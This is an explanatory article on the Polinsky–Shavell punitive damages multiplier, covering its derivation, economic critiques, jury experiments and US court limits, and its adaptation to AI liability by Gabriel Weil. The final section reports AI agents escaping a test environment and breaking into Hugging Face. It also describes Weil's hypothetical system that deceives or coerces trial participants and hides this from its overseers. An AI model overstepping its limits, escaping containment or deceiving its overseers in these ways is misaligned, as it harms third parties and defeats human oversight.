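# The Polinsky–Shavell damages multiplier and its use in AI liability proposals

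## How the rule was derived, from Bentham to 1998

The Polinsky–Shavell damages multiplier is a rule from law and economics for setting damages when people who cause harm often escape paying for it. Total damages under the rule equal the harm divided by the probability of liability, meaning the chance that a victim identifies the injurer, sues, wins and collects. An injurer who pays on only one occasion in four should pay four times the harm on that occasion. The rule is named after the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford Law School and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. The idea is much older than their 1998 article, *Punitive Damages*, which used the rule to argue that American courts award punitive damages in many cases that do not warrant them. Since 2023 the idea has also appeared in writing about artificial intelligence, where the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using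 punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

### What damages are for

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the harm the victim suffered. American courts sometimes add punitive damages. In *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*, a Congressional Research Service report, Burrows (2007) gives their purposes as deterrence and retribution, and notes that the US Supreme Court regards them as an expression of the jury's moral condemnation. Whether an injurer owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, injurers are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they are liable for the harm they cause regardless of the care they took.

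Economists regard compensation in tort law as a means of keeping down the total cost of accidents, whereas many lawyers regard it as the law's main purpose. Visscher's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* includes in that total the precautions people take, the harm that still happens, the burden on whoever has to bear a loss, and the expense of running the legal system. A factory that can pollute its neighbours for free has no financial reason to buy a filter. If it has to pay for the damage, it will compare the price of the filter with the damage the filter would prevent, which is also the comparison that matters to society. Having to pay for harm also affects how much the factory produces.

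The economic theory behind the rule accepts that some accidents are not worth preventing. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) gives the example of a factory that could prevent $1 million of harm by installing a $2 million smoke arrestor. On the economic view, the factory should not install it. A firm should spend on precautions until another dollar spent reduces expected harm (the size of a harm times its probability) by just a dollar. A strictly liable firm will choose that level of spending on its own if it always pays damages equal to the harm it causes.

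### Before 1998

The thought that a penalty should rise as the chance of catching the offender falls goes back a long way. Visscher finds an instance in the laws of Eshnunna, in ancient Mesopotamia, from about 2000 BC. A man caught by day in the house or field of a palace or temple dignitary had to pay ten shekels of silver; a man caught there at night faced death. (Intruders at night may simply have frightened people more, so this is suggestive at best.)

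Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the principle itself to two Enlightenment reformers. Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments*, from the 1760s, contains an early version, and Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, stated it more explicitly in *A Theory of Legislation* (1802). In modern economics, the principle owes most of its prominence to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which modelled the offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. A certain fine of $100 and a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine then deter equally well, provided the offender is indifferent to risk itself.

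Extending this reasoning from fines to damages took little adjustment, since deterrence depends on what the injurer pays, whether the money goes to the state or to the victim. Dorsey Ellis and Robert Cooter both published economic analyses of punitive damages in 1982, and William Landes and Richard Posner covered the subject in their 1987 book on tort law. The bibliography of the *Punitive Damages* chapter in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics lists eight papers from a single 1989 volume of the *Alabama Law Review*. By then the multiplier was in the textbooks, including one by Polinsky. The 1998 article was therefore far from the first treatment of the principle, though Craswell describes it as the most comprehensive.

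### The derivation

Let H be the harm, p the probability of liability, and D the total damages that a court awards when it does find the injurer liable. Someone who causes H can expect to pay p × D. With ordinary compensatory damages D equals H, so the expected payment is only pH, which falls short of the harm whenever p is below 1. To close the gap, set expected liability equal to harm and solve for D:

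pD = H, so D = H/p.

Of this total, H is compensation. The rest is the punitive part:

H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p.

The damages multiplier is 1/p, where p is the probability that a court finds the injurer liable when it ought to. Harms for which the law never meant to impose liability therefore do not lower p. At p = 50% the multiplier is 2, and the punitive award equals the compensatory one. At p = 1% it is 100, and the punitive award is 99 times the compensatory one. At p = 100% the punitive award is zero.

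Craswell gives an example similar to one that Polinsky and Shavell use. A firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, so the expected harm is $60,000. The firm could alter its operations so that the leak, still a 1% risk, would do only $5 million of damage, which would lower the expected harm to $50,000. The alteration is worth $10,000 to society, so the firm should make it if it costs less than that.

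If the firm always pays for its leaks, the alteration cuts its expected liability from $60,000 to $50,000, so the firm saves the same $10,000 that society does. If the firm has only a 25% chance of liability when a leak happens, its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.25 × $6 million = $15,000 without the alteration and 0.01 × 0.25 × $5 million = $12,500 with it, a saving of only $2,500. The firm will therefore not make an alteration that costs $6,000, even though it would save society $10,000.

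When p is 25%, the multiplier is four. The firm would owe $24 million for the serious leak, of which $18 million is punitive, and $20 million for the milder one. Expected liability is 0.01 × 0.25 × $24 million = $60,000 without the alteration and 0.01 × 0.25 × $20 million = $50,000 with it, so the alteration again saves the firm $10,000. The multiplier also makes total expected liability equal to expected harm. Without it, a firm that expects to pay $15,000 for $60,000 of expected harm will do too much of whatever causes the leaks, even if it does it carefully.

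The example assumes strict liability, and the case for a multiplier can be weaker under negligence. Suppose the alteration costs $6,000, reasonable care requires it, and courts never make mistakes about who took reasonable care. Even without a multiplier, a firm that skips the alteration faces an expected liability of $15,000 and a firm that makes it faces none, so making it is already cheaper. Craswell points out that the penalty in such a regime only has to be large enough to induce compliance, and that raising it further changes nothing because a careful firm never pays. But real courts make mistakes, so a careful firm might still lose. Every increase in damages then pushes it towards more precaution, and the exact size of the award matters again.

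Injurers escape liability for several reasons, few of which involve deliberate concealment. The victim of a hit-and-run may never learn who the driver was. Someone with cancer may be unable to prove that a man-made carcinogen caused it when the disease could have developed naturally, an example Visscher takes from Polinsky and Shavell. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, each may find a lawsuit not worth the cost, which economists call rational apathy. Some injurers do hide what they did, as in Calandrillo's example of a car company that repaints cars and sells them as new. These obstacles compound, so if victims identify the injurer 80% of the time, half of those victims sue, and half of the suits succeed, p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%, and the multiplier is five.

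### What Polinsky and Shavell concluded

In their 1998 article, Polinsky and Shavell use this arithmetic to argue that, for purposes of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. The "only if" is the more controversial part. Most people would accept that a polluter who dumps waste at night should pay extra, but fewer would accept that a flagrantly reckless company should pay only compensation because it acted in full public view.

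They also mention a separate case for punitive damages, unrelated to escaping liability, for malicious acts that bring the wrongdoer a gain society does not count. Someone who destroys a neighbour's flower garden out of spite may enjoy it more than the flowers were worth, so damages equal to the harm would not deter him. To deter him, damages have to exceed his pleasure in the act, whatever p is.

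The formula gives little weight to the reprehensibility of the defendant's conduct or to the defendant's wealth, both of which American courts stress. Reprehensibility matters only indirectly, since people who do harm on purpose often try to conceal it and so lower p. Wealth may matter for individuals, because a given sum means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a larger threat may be needed to deter them. But a company choosing whether to spend $100 on a safety device or pay $200 in damages will buy the device whether its profits run to thousands or billions. Tying awards to wealth would also penalise size twice. Suppose that a punitive award is 1% of a company's net worth and that companies commit one punishable tort for every $100 million of net worth. A $100 million company then pays $1 million in total, or 1% of its net worth, while a $1 billion company pays $10 million ten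 times, or 10% of its net worth.

Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical that damages awards against corporations serve the goal of punishment, as distinct from deterrence. An award against an individual punishes that individual, but an award against a corporation often leaves the culpable employees no worse off, since the company may be unable to identify them or they may have retired. Shareholders pay instead, as do customers through higher prices. This objection does not undermine the deterrence argument, even though the same people pay, because deterrence requires only that the company count the cost when it makes decisions, not that the culpable employees suffer.

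The clearest application is the large, conspicuous accident. In March 1989 the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled eleven million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. No one could have failed to notice, or wondered whose oil it was. With p close to 1, the punitive part H(1 − p)/p is close to zero; even at p = 95% it comes to about 5% of the harm. The jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, against compensation that Calandrillo puts at about $500 million once settlements and other payments are included. For the multiplier to justify a total of eleven times the harm, Exxon would have had to stand only a 9% chance of liability. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that the case called for no punitive damages. (Exxon had supported their research, which is worth knowing, although it has no bearing on the algebra.)

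How much of the harm Exxon had paid for is disputed. Judge Kleinfeld, on the appeal in 2001, described the plaintiffs as almost entirely compensated years earlier. Calandrillo, who contributed to a brief on the plaintiffs' side, counters that maritime law barred recovery for much of the real damage, such as emotional distress and falling prices in fisheries that the oil never reached. If so, Exxon did escape paying for part of the harm, and compensatory damages alone were too low to deter. Visscher reports Polinsky and Shavell's answer that if a type of loss deserves to count, courts should include it in compensatory damages, which they award far more often than punitive damages and measure more accurately. That seems right as a way to design the law, but it helps little in a case where the law on compensation has not changed. Either way, the two sides disagree about the size of H, and both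 could accept the formula.

Awards that are too high also cause harm. Calandrillo illustrates this with a company that ships oil and can choose a single, double or triple hull. Producing the oil costs $20 per unit, and a spill does $100 of harm. The table's fourth column gives the full cost to society. The fifth gives the company's cost if it pays for only one spill in four and faces no multiplier, and the last gives its cost if it faces an extra $1,000 in punitive damages for every spill.

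| Hull | Cost of care | Chance of spill | Cost to society | Company's cost, p = 25%, no multiplier | Company's cost, p = 100%, $1,000 punitive award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $0 | 10% | $30 | $22.50 | $130 |
| Double | $4 | 3% | $27 | $24.75 | $57 |
| Triple | $10 | 2% | $32 | $30.50 | $52 |

Society does best with double hulls. A company that usually escapes liability picks single hulls, and a multiplier of four would correct that choice. A company facing the arbitrary $1,000 award picks triple hulls, which cost more than the spills they prevent, and has to charge $52 to cover its expected liability. Calandrillo imagines four customers who value the product at $60, $50, $40 and $25. The first three buy at a price of $27, but only the first buys at $52. If the punitive payments are counted as a transfer rather than a real cost, the net benefit to society falls from $69 to $28.

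### What must hold for the rule to work

A court must estimate p, which is harder than estimating harm because the cases in which injurers escaped liability never reached a court. Errors also matter much more when p is small. Mistaking 50% for 49% barely changes the multiplier, while mistaking 2% for 1% doubles it from 50 to 100. As Craswell notes, deterrence depends on what the firm believes p to be when it decides how careful to be, so a court would later need to reconstruct that belief or assume it was accurate. A large award can also raise p by attracting new plaintiffs. If one victim in ten sues, and a multiplier of ten brings the other nine to court, the injurer pays ten times the harm it did.

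The defendant must also be able to pay. A defendant who cannot pay the damages owed is judgment-proof, and increasing those damages will not deter it any further. Shavell had written an article on this problem in 1986. Multiplying damages makes it worse. Suppose the firm in the toxic-leak example has only $10 million in assets. Without a multiplier, it can pay for either leak in full, and its incentive to choose the milder one is $2,500, which is too small. With a multiplier of four, it would owe $24 million or $20 million, so it would lose its entire $10 million in either case. The multiplier therefore gives the firm a stronger incentive to avoid leaks but removes its incentive to make them less severe.

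Firms can also give risky work to judgment-proof contractors. Calandrillo warns that large oil companies facing heavy punitive awards will hire thinly capitalised contractors to carry their oil. He cites the *Prestige*, a single-hulled tanker built in 1976 that sank off Spain in 2002, leaving a clean-up bill of more than $2 billion. A Liberian company owned the ship, a Greek one managed it, and a Russian oil trader had chartered it. He offers no direct evidence that fear of punitive damages produced that arrangement, but the incentive follows from the arithmetic.

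The last condition is that p does not depend on the defendant's conduct. In the toxic-leak example, the firm faces the same 25% chance of liability whether or not it alters its operations. If better behaviour lowered that chance, a fixed multiplier of four would no longer give the firm the right incentive.

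## What economists, juries and courts made of it, 1998 to 2010

### When taking care lowers the chance of paying

Careful firms are often harder to hold liable. Regulators may go easier on a firm that is visibly trying to make its leaks less severe, and such a firm may find it easier to convince a court that it met the legal standard. Craswell reworked the toxic-leak example to account for this and found that the multiplier can be enough for optimal deterrence but is almost never necessary.

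Suppose p is 25% if the firm leaves its operations alone and 10% if it alters them, and courts award only compensation. Expected liability is $15,000 without the alteration, as before, and 0.01 × 0.10 × $5 million = $5,000 with it. The alteration saves the firm $10,000, which equals its value to society, so the firm has the right incentive without a multiplier.

The firm pays far less than the harm it causes whether or not it alters its operations. But in deciding whether to alter them, it compares the cost with the reduction in its expected liability, so any amount it would pay either way doesn't affect the decision. A low p makes that reduction smaller, because each dollar of avoided harm saves the firm only part of a dollar. A p that falls as the firm improves makes the reduction larger, because the alteration also raises the firm's chance of paying nothing. The two effects cancel here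 only because Craswell chose numbers that make them cancel.

A multiplier can then lead firms to overspend on precaution. If two-thirds of firms skip the alteration and one-third make it, the average p is 20%, and a court might apply a multiplier of five to everyone. Expected liability becomes 0.01 × 0.25 × $30 million = $75,000 without the alteration and 0.01 × 0.10 × $25 million = $25,000 with it. Firms would spend up to $50,000 on an alteration worth $10,000. Even a constant multiplier of four, which looks right for firms that skip the alteration and too low for those that make it, would cut a firm's expected liability by $40,000 if it made the alteration.

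The rule works again if the court calculates p separately for each defendant. Careless firms get a multiplier of four and pay $24 million, careful firms get a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million, and their expected liability returns to $60,000 and $50,000 respectively. Craswell likens the rising multiplier to a tax on improvement that offsets the firm's gain from a lower p. But the firm that took more care and did less harm pays more than twice as much when it loses, which would be hard to explain to a jury.

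If the law has to use one multiplier m for everyone, the best value depends on how steeply p falls. Write H₀ and p₀ for the harm and the probability of liability without the precaution, and H₁ and p₁ for the same quantities with it. The firm's saving matches society's when

m(p₀H₀ − p₁H₁) = H₀ − H₁, so m = (H₀ − H₁)/(p₀H₀ − p₁H₁).

The 1% chance of a leak appears on both sides and cancels. With p₀ at 25%, the example gives these values:

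| p with the alteration | Firm's saving, compensation only | Best constant multiplier | Case-by-case multipliers (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 | 4, 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 | 4, 5 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 | 4, 10 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 | 4, 20 |

The first row shows the original rule. In the last row, full compensation already deters too much, so courts would do better to award 80% of the harm.

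Few legal systems calculate multipliers case by case. American antitrust law triples damages for every defendant, and most tort suits involve no multiplier at all. Craswell's constant multipliers are therefore closer to actual practice than the textbook rule. Their drawback appears in the 10% row, where the careful firm takes the right precautions but has reason to run too many such operations, because it expects to pay $5,000 for $50,000 of expected harm. Case-by-case multipliers give firms the right incentives for both precautions and the number of operations, provided the court can estimate each defendant's p.

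### Litigation costs, and gains that should not count

In *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (2005), Keith Hylton and Thomas Miceli address the problem that larger awards attract more plaintiffs and so raise p. They consider victims who know who injured them but don't sue if a lawsuit would cost them more than it brought in. In their model, the multiplier that deters correctly equals victims' total losses, including their legal costs, divided by the losses for which lawsuits compensate them.

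However, the lawsuits needed for perfect deterrence may cost more than the deterrence saves. In one of their examples, an injury costs the victim $100, a lawsuit costs each side $61, and care costs the injurer $20 and cuts the chance of injury from 75% to 25%. Charging the injurer for both the injury and the victim's legal costs would mean damages of $161. Care then prevents $50 of expected harm for $20, a gain of $30. But injuries still happen a quarter of the time, so lawsuits cost 0.25 × $122 = $30.50 on average. Society would be slightly better off if nobody sued, and courts could achieve this by setting damages below the $61 it costs a victim to sue. The multiplier that minimises total social cost is always lower than the one that deters perfectly, and can be less than one.

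To estimate the deterrence multiplier for the United States, they used two RAND Corporation studies, one of tort litigation in 1985 and one of accidental injuries in the later 1980s. Victims had direct losses of $175.9 billion and legal costs of about $8 billion, roughly eight times the $23 billion or so they received from lawsuits. Including workers' compensation, disability programmes and claims insurers settled before a lawsuit was filed raised total compensation to $68 billion and lowered the ratio to 2.7. Because a higher multiplier would lower the ratio further, the correct multiplier had to lie between 1 and 2.7, and they chose roughly two. The same method gave a multiplier of about 1.5 for car accidents and no case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice.

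RAND also found that only about one injury in ten led to an attempt to collect from someone liable. Dividing by that probability would give a multiplier of at least ten, which Hylton and Miceli consider far too high. They acknowledge that their own figure of about two is rough. Settling near the middle of a range is a convention, and the $175.9 billion appears to include accidents for which nobody but the victim was responsible. Still, the gap between two and ten suggests that the simple formula can be badly wrong when p is low mainly because suing is expensive.

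The multiplier assumes that the law wants injurers to pay for the harm they do and then decide for themselves whether to continue. In *Punitive Damages and the Economic Theory of Penalties* (1998), Hylton distinguished that aim from removing the injurer's gain. Oil shipping is useful even though it causes spills, so the law should make shippers pay for spills but allow them to keep operating. Fraud and assault have no useful level, so the penalty only has to be large enough that the offender never profits. A larger penalty does no harm, since none of the offence is worth preserving. The harder cases involve reckless conduct within a useful business, such as leaving a drunk captain in charge of an oil tanker. Whether a court should charge for the harm or try to eliminate the conduct depends on whether it is considering the shipping, which is worth having, or the drunkenness, which is not.

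### Whether people would apply the rule

Polinsky and Shavell drafted a model instruction for jurors to set punitive damages by the probability of escaping liability. Several experiments then tested whether jurors would do so. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), by the law professor Cass Sunstein and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade, had already found a general problem with dollar awards. Its 899 jury-eligible participants largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, but they disagreed widely on the dollar amount.

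Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman next tested p directly. For *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), a survey firm recruited 699 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona. Each read three injury cases: a child who swallowed pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof, a botched leg operation and a defective steering system. In every case the company made about $150 million a year and already owed $200,000 in compensation. The only number that changed was the share of such incidents in which the company ends up paying: 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large awards. The last column applies H(1 − p)/p to the $200,000.

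| Probability of liability | Average punitive award | Punitive award under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $894,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,000 | $800,000 |

The rule calls for an award about 25 times larger in the first row than in the last. The actual averages rose slightly from the first row to the last, but the increase was not statistically significant.

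These respondents might not have understood why p matters, so a second study surveyed 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where deterrence theory is part of the first-year curriculum. It asked whether they approved of policies based on the theory. One question described an employer whose "grotesquely reckless" practices had severely injured a worker. The judge had set aside the punitive award because the worker was certain to be compensated. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. Three-quarters also rejected a proposal to raise tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax inspectors.

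Neither study told people to use the formula, but the economist W. Kip Viscusi instructed 353 jury-eligible citizens to do so. His paper *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (Viscusi 2000) reported that only a small minority arrived at the correct figure. When a plaintiff's lawyer proposed a sum, or the press had reported similar awards, respondents tended to drop the formula and follow the number they had heard. This is a more serious problem for the rule than the Phoenix result, because it suggests that a clearer instruction would not be enough. It is weaker evidence against having a judge or an agency do the arithmetic, a possibility that Sunstein and his co-authors had raised in 1997.

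Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, examined whether punitive damages deter at all by comparing the four states that did not allow them with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1992 the four had about 10 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, against 13.5 elsewhere, and he found no significant deterrent effect after controlling for differences between the states. He recommended abolishing punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases. However, his comparison covers only the awards that juries actually made. If those awards bore no relation to p, it provides little evidence about how well awards based on p would deter.

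Exxon paid for some of this research while it was fighting the $5 billion *Exxon Valdez* verdict, as the 1997 study, the Phoenix experiment and Viscusi's comparison of states all acknowledge. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, notes that Exxon later cited the research in its own litigation. He also criticises the wider programme of experiments for using very short mock trials, leaving out the defendant's arguments and counter-proposals on damages, and ignoring evidence from real verdicts. In Florida, for instance, he and a colleague had counted only about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998.

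These are good reasons to doubt sweeping claims that juries are incompetent. They are weaker objections to the Phoenix result, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the three probabilities and everyone read equally one-sided cases. But a real defence lawyer might have explained to the jury why p mattered.

Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, accepts that the gaps between jurors' decisions and the researchers' standards are real. He mainly objects that the researchers judge juries by optimal deterrence and ignore retribution. On the retributive view, a court awards punitive damages to condemn the defendant's conduct and to redress the wrong to the victim. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that a wrongdoer treats the victim as worth less than himself, and that punishment reasserts the victim's worth. On this view, a company that knowingly endangers its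 workers in plain sight deserves punishment even if every worker is fully compensated, which is roughly what the Chicago students thought. An honest mistake that is hard to trace deserves none, although the formula would multiply the damages for it.

Polinsky and Shavell answer that shareholders and customers bear the cost of punishing a corporation, which weakens the case for retribution against large companies. But a victim may value public condemnation no matter who pays. The objection is that punitive damages have purposes besides deterrence, and it does not affect the algebra.

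### The bedbug case

Some judges were more receptive. The clearest judicial use of the rule is Richard Posner's opinion in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003). Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, had covered punitive damages in a 1987 book with William Landes. The plaintiffs, a brother and sister, had been bitten by bedbugs at a Motel 6 in the city. The motel had known about the infestation since 1998, when it turned down an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. Staff had orders to call the insects ticks, and the plaintiffs' room was on a list of rooms not to rent until treated. The jury gave each plaintiff $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1.

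Posner upheld the awards. The harm to each guest was slight and hard to measure, so few guests would sue, and concealing the bugs let the motel keep renting rooms. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should be punished twice as heavily when he is caught. He noted that each plaintiff's total of $191,000 came to $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms, but he did not estimate p. For the formula to produce that total, a bitten guest's chance of recovering would have had to be about 2.6%, which is plausible for bedbug bites, though nobody had measured it.

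### The Supreme Court's limits

By then the Supreme Court had begun to use the Constitution's guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the case of the repainted cars, it struck down a $2 million punitive award for $4,000 of harm. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. It also accepted that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, which left some room for a multiplier.

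*Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001) dealt with the rule more directly. In a dispute over advertisements for a pocket tool, a jury had awarded $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages. The Court had to decide whether appeal judges should review such punitive awards afresh. If a punitive award were a calculation of the amount needed for deterrence, it might count as a finding of fact, which the Seventh Amendment largely bars judges from re-examining. The Court discussed Polinsky and Shavell's formula but said that juries do not normally calibrate awards that finely, however attractive the formula might be as policy. It cited the experiments by Schkade and colleagues, and added that deterrence is only one purpose of punitive damages. Appeal courts could therefore review the awards afresh.

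The conflict sharpened in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle a claim against its customers, exposing them to a judgment far above their policy limit. The Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation, partly because it reasoned that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Taken literally, that value of p implies a multiplier of 50,000. The US Supreme Court answered that this argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells, and that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process. The Utah court then cut the punitive award to about $9 million.

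A ratio of nine to one allows total damages of ten times the harm, which satisfies the formula as long as p is at least 10%. At p = 1%, the same ceiling limits expected liability to a tenth of the harm. The Court kept the exception for injuries that are hard to detect, and said that a small award for an especially egregious act might also justify a higher ratio. *Mathias*, decided six months later, fits within those exceptions.

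*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limited the arguments for a multiplier more than its size. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other Oregon smokers like her husband. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, since the defendant cannot raise defences against them. The jury may still consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Under a multiplier, a winning plaintiff's award includes an amount for victims who never sued. A lawyer could try to present 1/p as a correction for the chance that the defendant would have escaped liability for this one injury, but it is easiest to explain to a jury as punishment for injuring the other victims, which the Court prohibited.

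The Exxon litigation reached the Supreme Court in 2008, after lower courts had reduced the punitive award to $2.5 billion. *Exxon v. Baker* set a maximum ratio of one to one between punitive and compensatory damages, which cut the award to about $507.5 million. The limit is a rule of federal maritime law, which Congress can change, not a constitutional one. Justice Souter's opinion sought to make awards predictable and used the median ratio in past verdicts as its guide. Rodgers (2009) notes in *Punitive Decisionmaking* that the opinion set aside cases where low "odds of detection" had justified higher awards. Rodgers also notes, with some sarcasm, that the Court cited research on erratic juries while declining to rely on it because Exxon had funded it. *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, which Viscusi co-wrote, objects that a median is not a scientific basis for an upper bound.

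Exxon still paid far more than the formula would have required, since nobody could have missed the spill. Calandrillo argues that a fixed ratio makes no economic sense. Where liability is certain, any punitive award is too high for deterrence, and where wrongdoers nearly always escape, a single-digit ratio is too low. This criticism is correct as economics. The best defence of a ceiling is that it limits the harm when a court misjudges a small p, but it also underdeters the best-hidden wrongs, for which the multiplier was most useful.

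The Court's later cases left these limits in place. *Atlantic Sounding v. Townsend* (2009) and *Dutra Group v. Batterton* (2019) concerned which maritime claims allow punitive damages at all. In 2021 the Court declined to hear Johnson & Johnson's appeal in a talcum powder case where the Missouri courts had upheld about $1.6 billion in punitive damages on top of $500 million in compensation.

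## Formulas for AI catastrophes, 2023 and 2024

An AI developer can escape paying for harm because nobody discovers whose system caused it, or because the harm is so large that no court could collect the damages. The rule D = H/p works only for the first problem. The economist Robin Hanson and then Gabriel Weil tried to solve the second with their own formulas.

### Harm that nobody traces

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent but did not at first know whose it was, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible, according to its own account, summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI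 made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials found during an internal investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Without that investigation, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue for its losses.

For harm of this kind, p lies between 0 and 1 and the 1998 rule applies directly. If a break-in does $2 million of damage and victims can trace one break-in in four, total damages should be $8 million. This example is invented, and nobody knows the real value of p.

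OpenAI itself supplied the missing link, so p depended partly on its own conduct, a complication Craswell identified. If courts award only compensation, a developer that always discloses its role pays $2 million per break-in, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay $500,000. Multiplying everyone's damages by four raises those amounts to $8 million and $2 million, which widens the gap. The incentive to keep quiet disappears only if courts charge developers that come forward for the harm alone and apply the multiplier only to developers that someone else identified.

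No one seems to have worked out a multiplier for untraced AI harm. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil mentions that punitive damages could make up for victims who never sue, perhaps all but one in 10,000, but his own formula deals with harm for which damages can't be collected. Srinivasan (2026) instead proposes raising p, the probability that the injurer is held liable. She argues that liability law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user, whereas companies now combine agents from several providers. She wants lawmakers to require the infrastructure to trace what each agent did. Raising p from 25% to 100% would give developers the same incentive as quadrupling damages. It would also compensate the three in four victims who would get nothing under a multiplier.

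### Harm too large to collect

Tracing does not help with the harms that worry Weil most. After human extinction, nobody would remain to sue, and a lesser catastrophe could still stop the courts from functioning. Even if the courts survived, the developer of an AI system that killed a million people would owe more than it and its insurers could pay.

For extinction, p is effectively zero and H/p is undefined, because no court could ever collect the larger payment. After a million deaths, the developer would pay everything it had, but it would pay the same after two million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem.

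Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the money earlier, after accidents small enough for the defendant to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much worse. His recurring example is a system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and does not tell its human overseers. Some participants fall ill and sue. The system's goal was only to complete a trial, but the people who deployed it probably could not have been sure that its goals were so limited.

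The simplest version of the calculation needs two quantities. Let N be the expected uninsurable harm of a deployment, which is the size of each possible uninsurable catastrophe times its probability, added up. Let q be the probability that the deployment leads to a compensable incident, meaning an actual harm small enough for a court to award damages and collect them. If the court adds a punitive award A after such an incident, the developer expects to pay qA. Setting that equal to the expected uninsurable harm gives

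qA = N, so A = N/q.

With N at $2 billion and q at 50%, the award is $4 billion. The developer also owes ordinary compensation for the incident, so its total expected liability covers both compensable and uncompensable harm. This simplified version of Weil's scheme assumes that a deployment causes at most one compensable incident, that the victims always sue and win, and that the developer can pay.

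Weil adopts Polinsky and Shavell's idea that punitive damages should correct for underdeterrence, by imposing higher damages in the cases courts can reach to make up for those they cannot. In his view, that rationale does not require the malice or recklessness that American courts normally demand before awarding punitive damages.

He adds a charge for harm that did not happen. H/p starts from the injury the plaintiff suffered, while N/q starts from an estimate of what might have happened to people who were in fact unharmed. Because N/q leaves out the plaintiff's own injury, the punitive award is the same after a $10,000 incident as after a $10 million one. The denominators also differ, since p is the chance of paying for the harm in question and q is the chance that a different, smaller harm occurs.

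### Weil's formula

Real incidents vary in size and in how closely they relate to a catastrophe, and many people may sue over the same one. Weil gives a formula for dividing the charge among them in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that accompanied his paper. The punitive award S for one plaintiff is

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ).

- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that courts could not in practice make it pay for.
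- Cₚ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- Cₜ is the total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- Eₚ is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, or roughly the percentage by which that risk falls when precautions cut the expected injury by 1%.
- Eₐ is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

N is the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the defendant trained or deployed the system, using information the defendant had or should have had. Hindsight would distort it in both directions. An incident makes it more likely that the system was dangerous all along, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. In the interview, Weil says juries could treat the way the system failed as some evidence of what the developer should have known.

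He suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, and the probability that it would do so if it could. If both probabilities were 1% and the harm were $1 trillion, the route would add $100 million to N. The total would be a lower bound, since evaluators will not think of every route.

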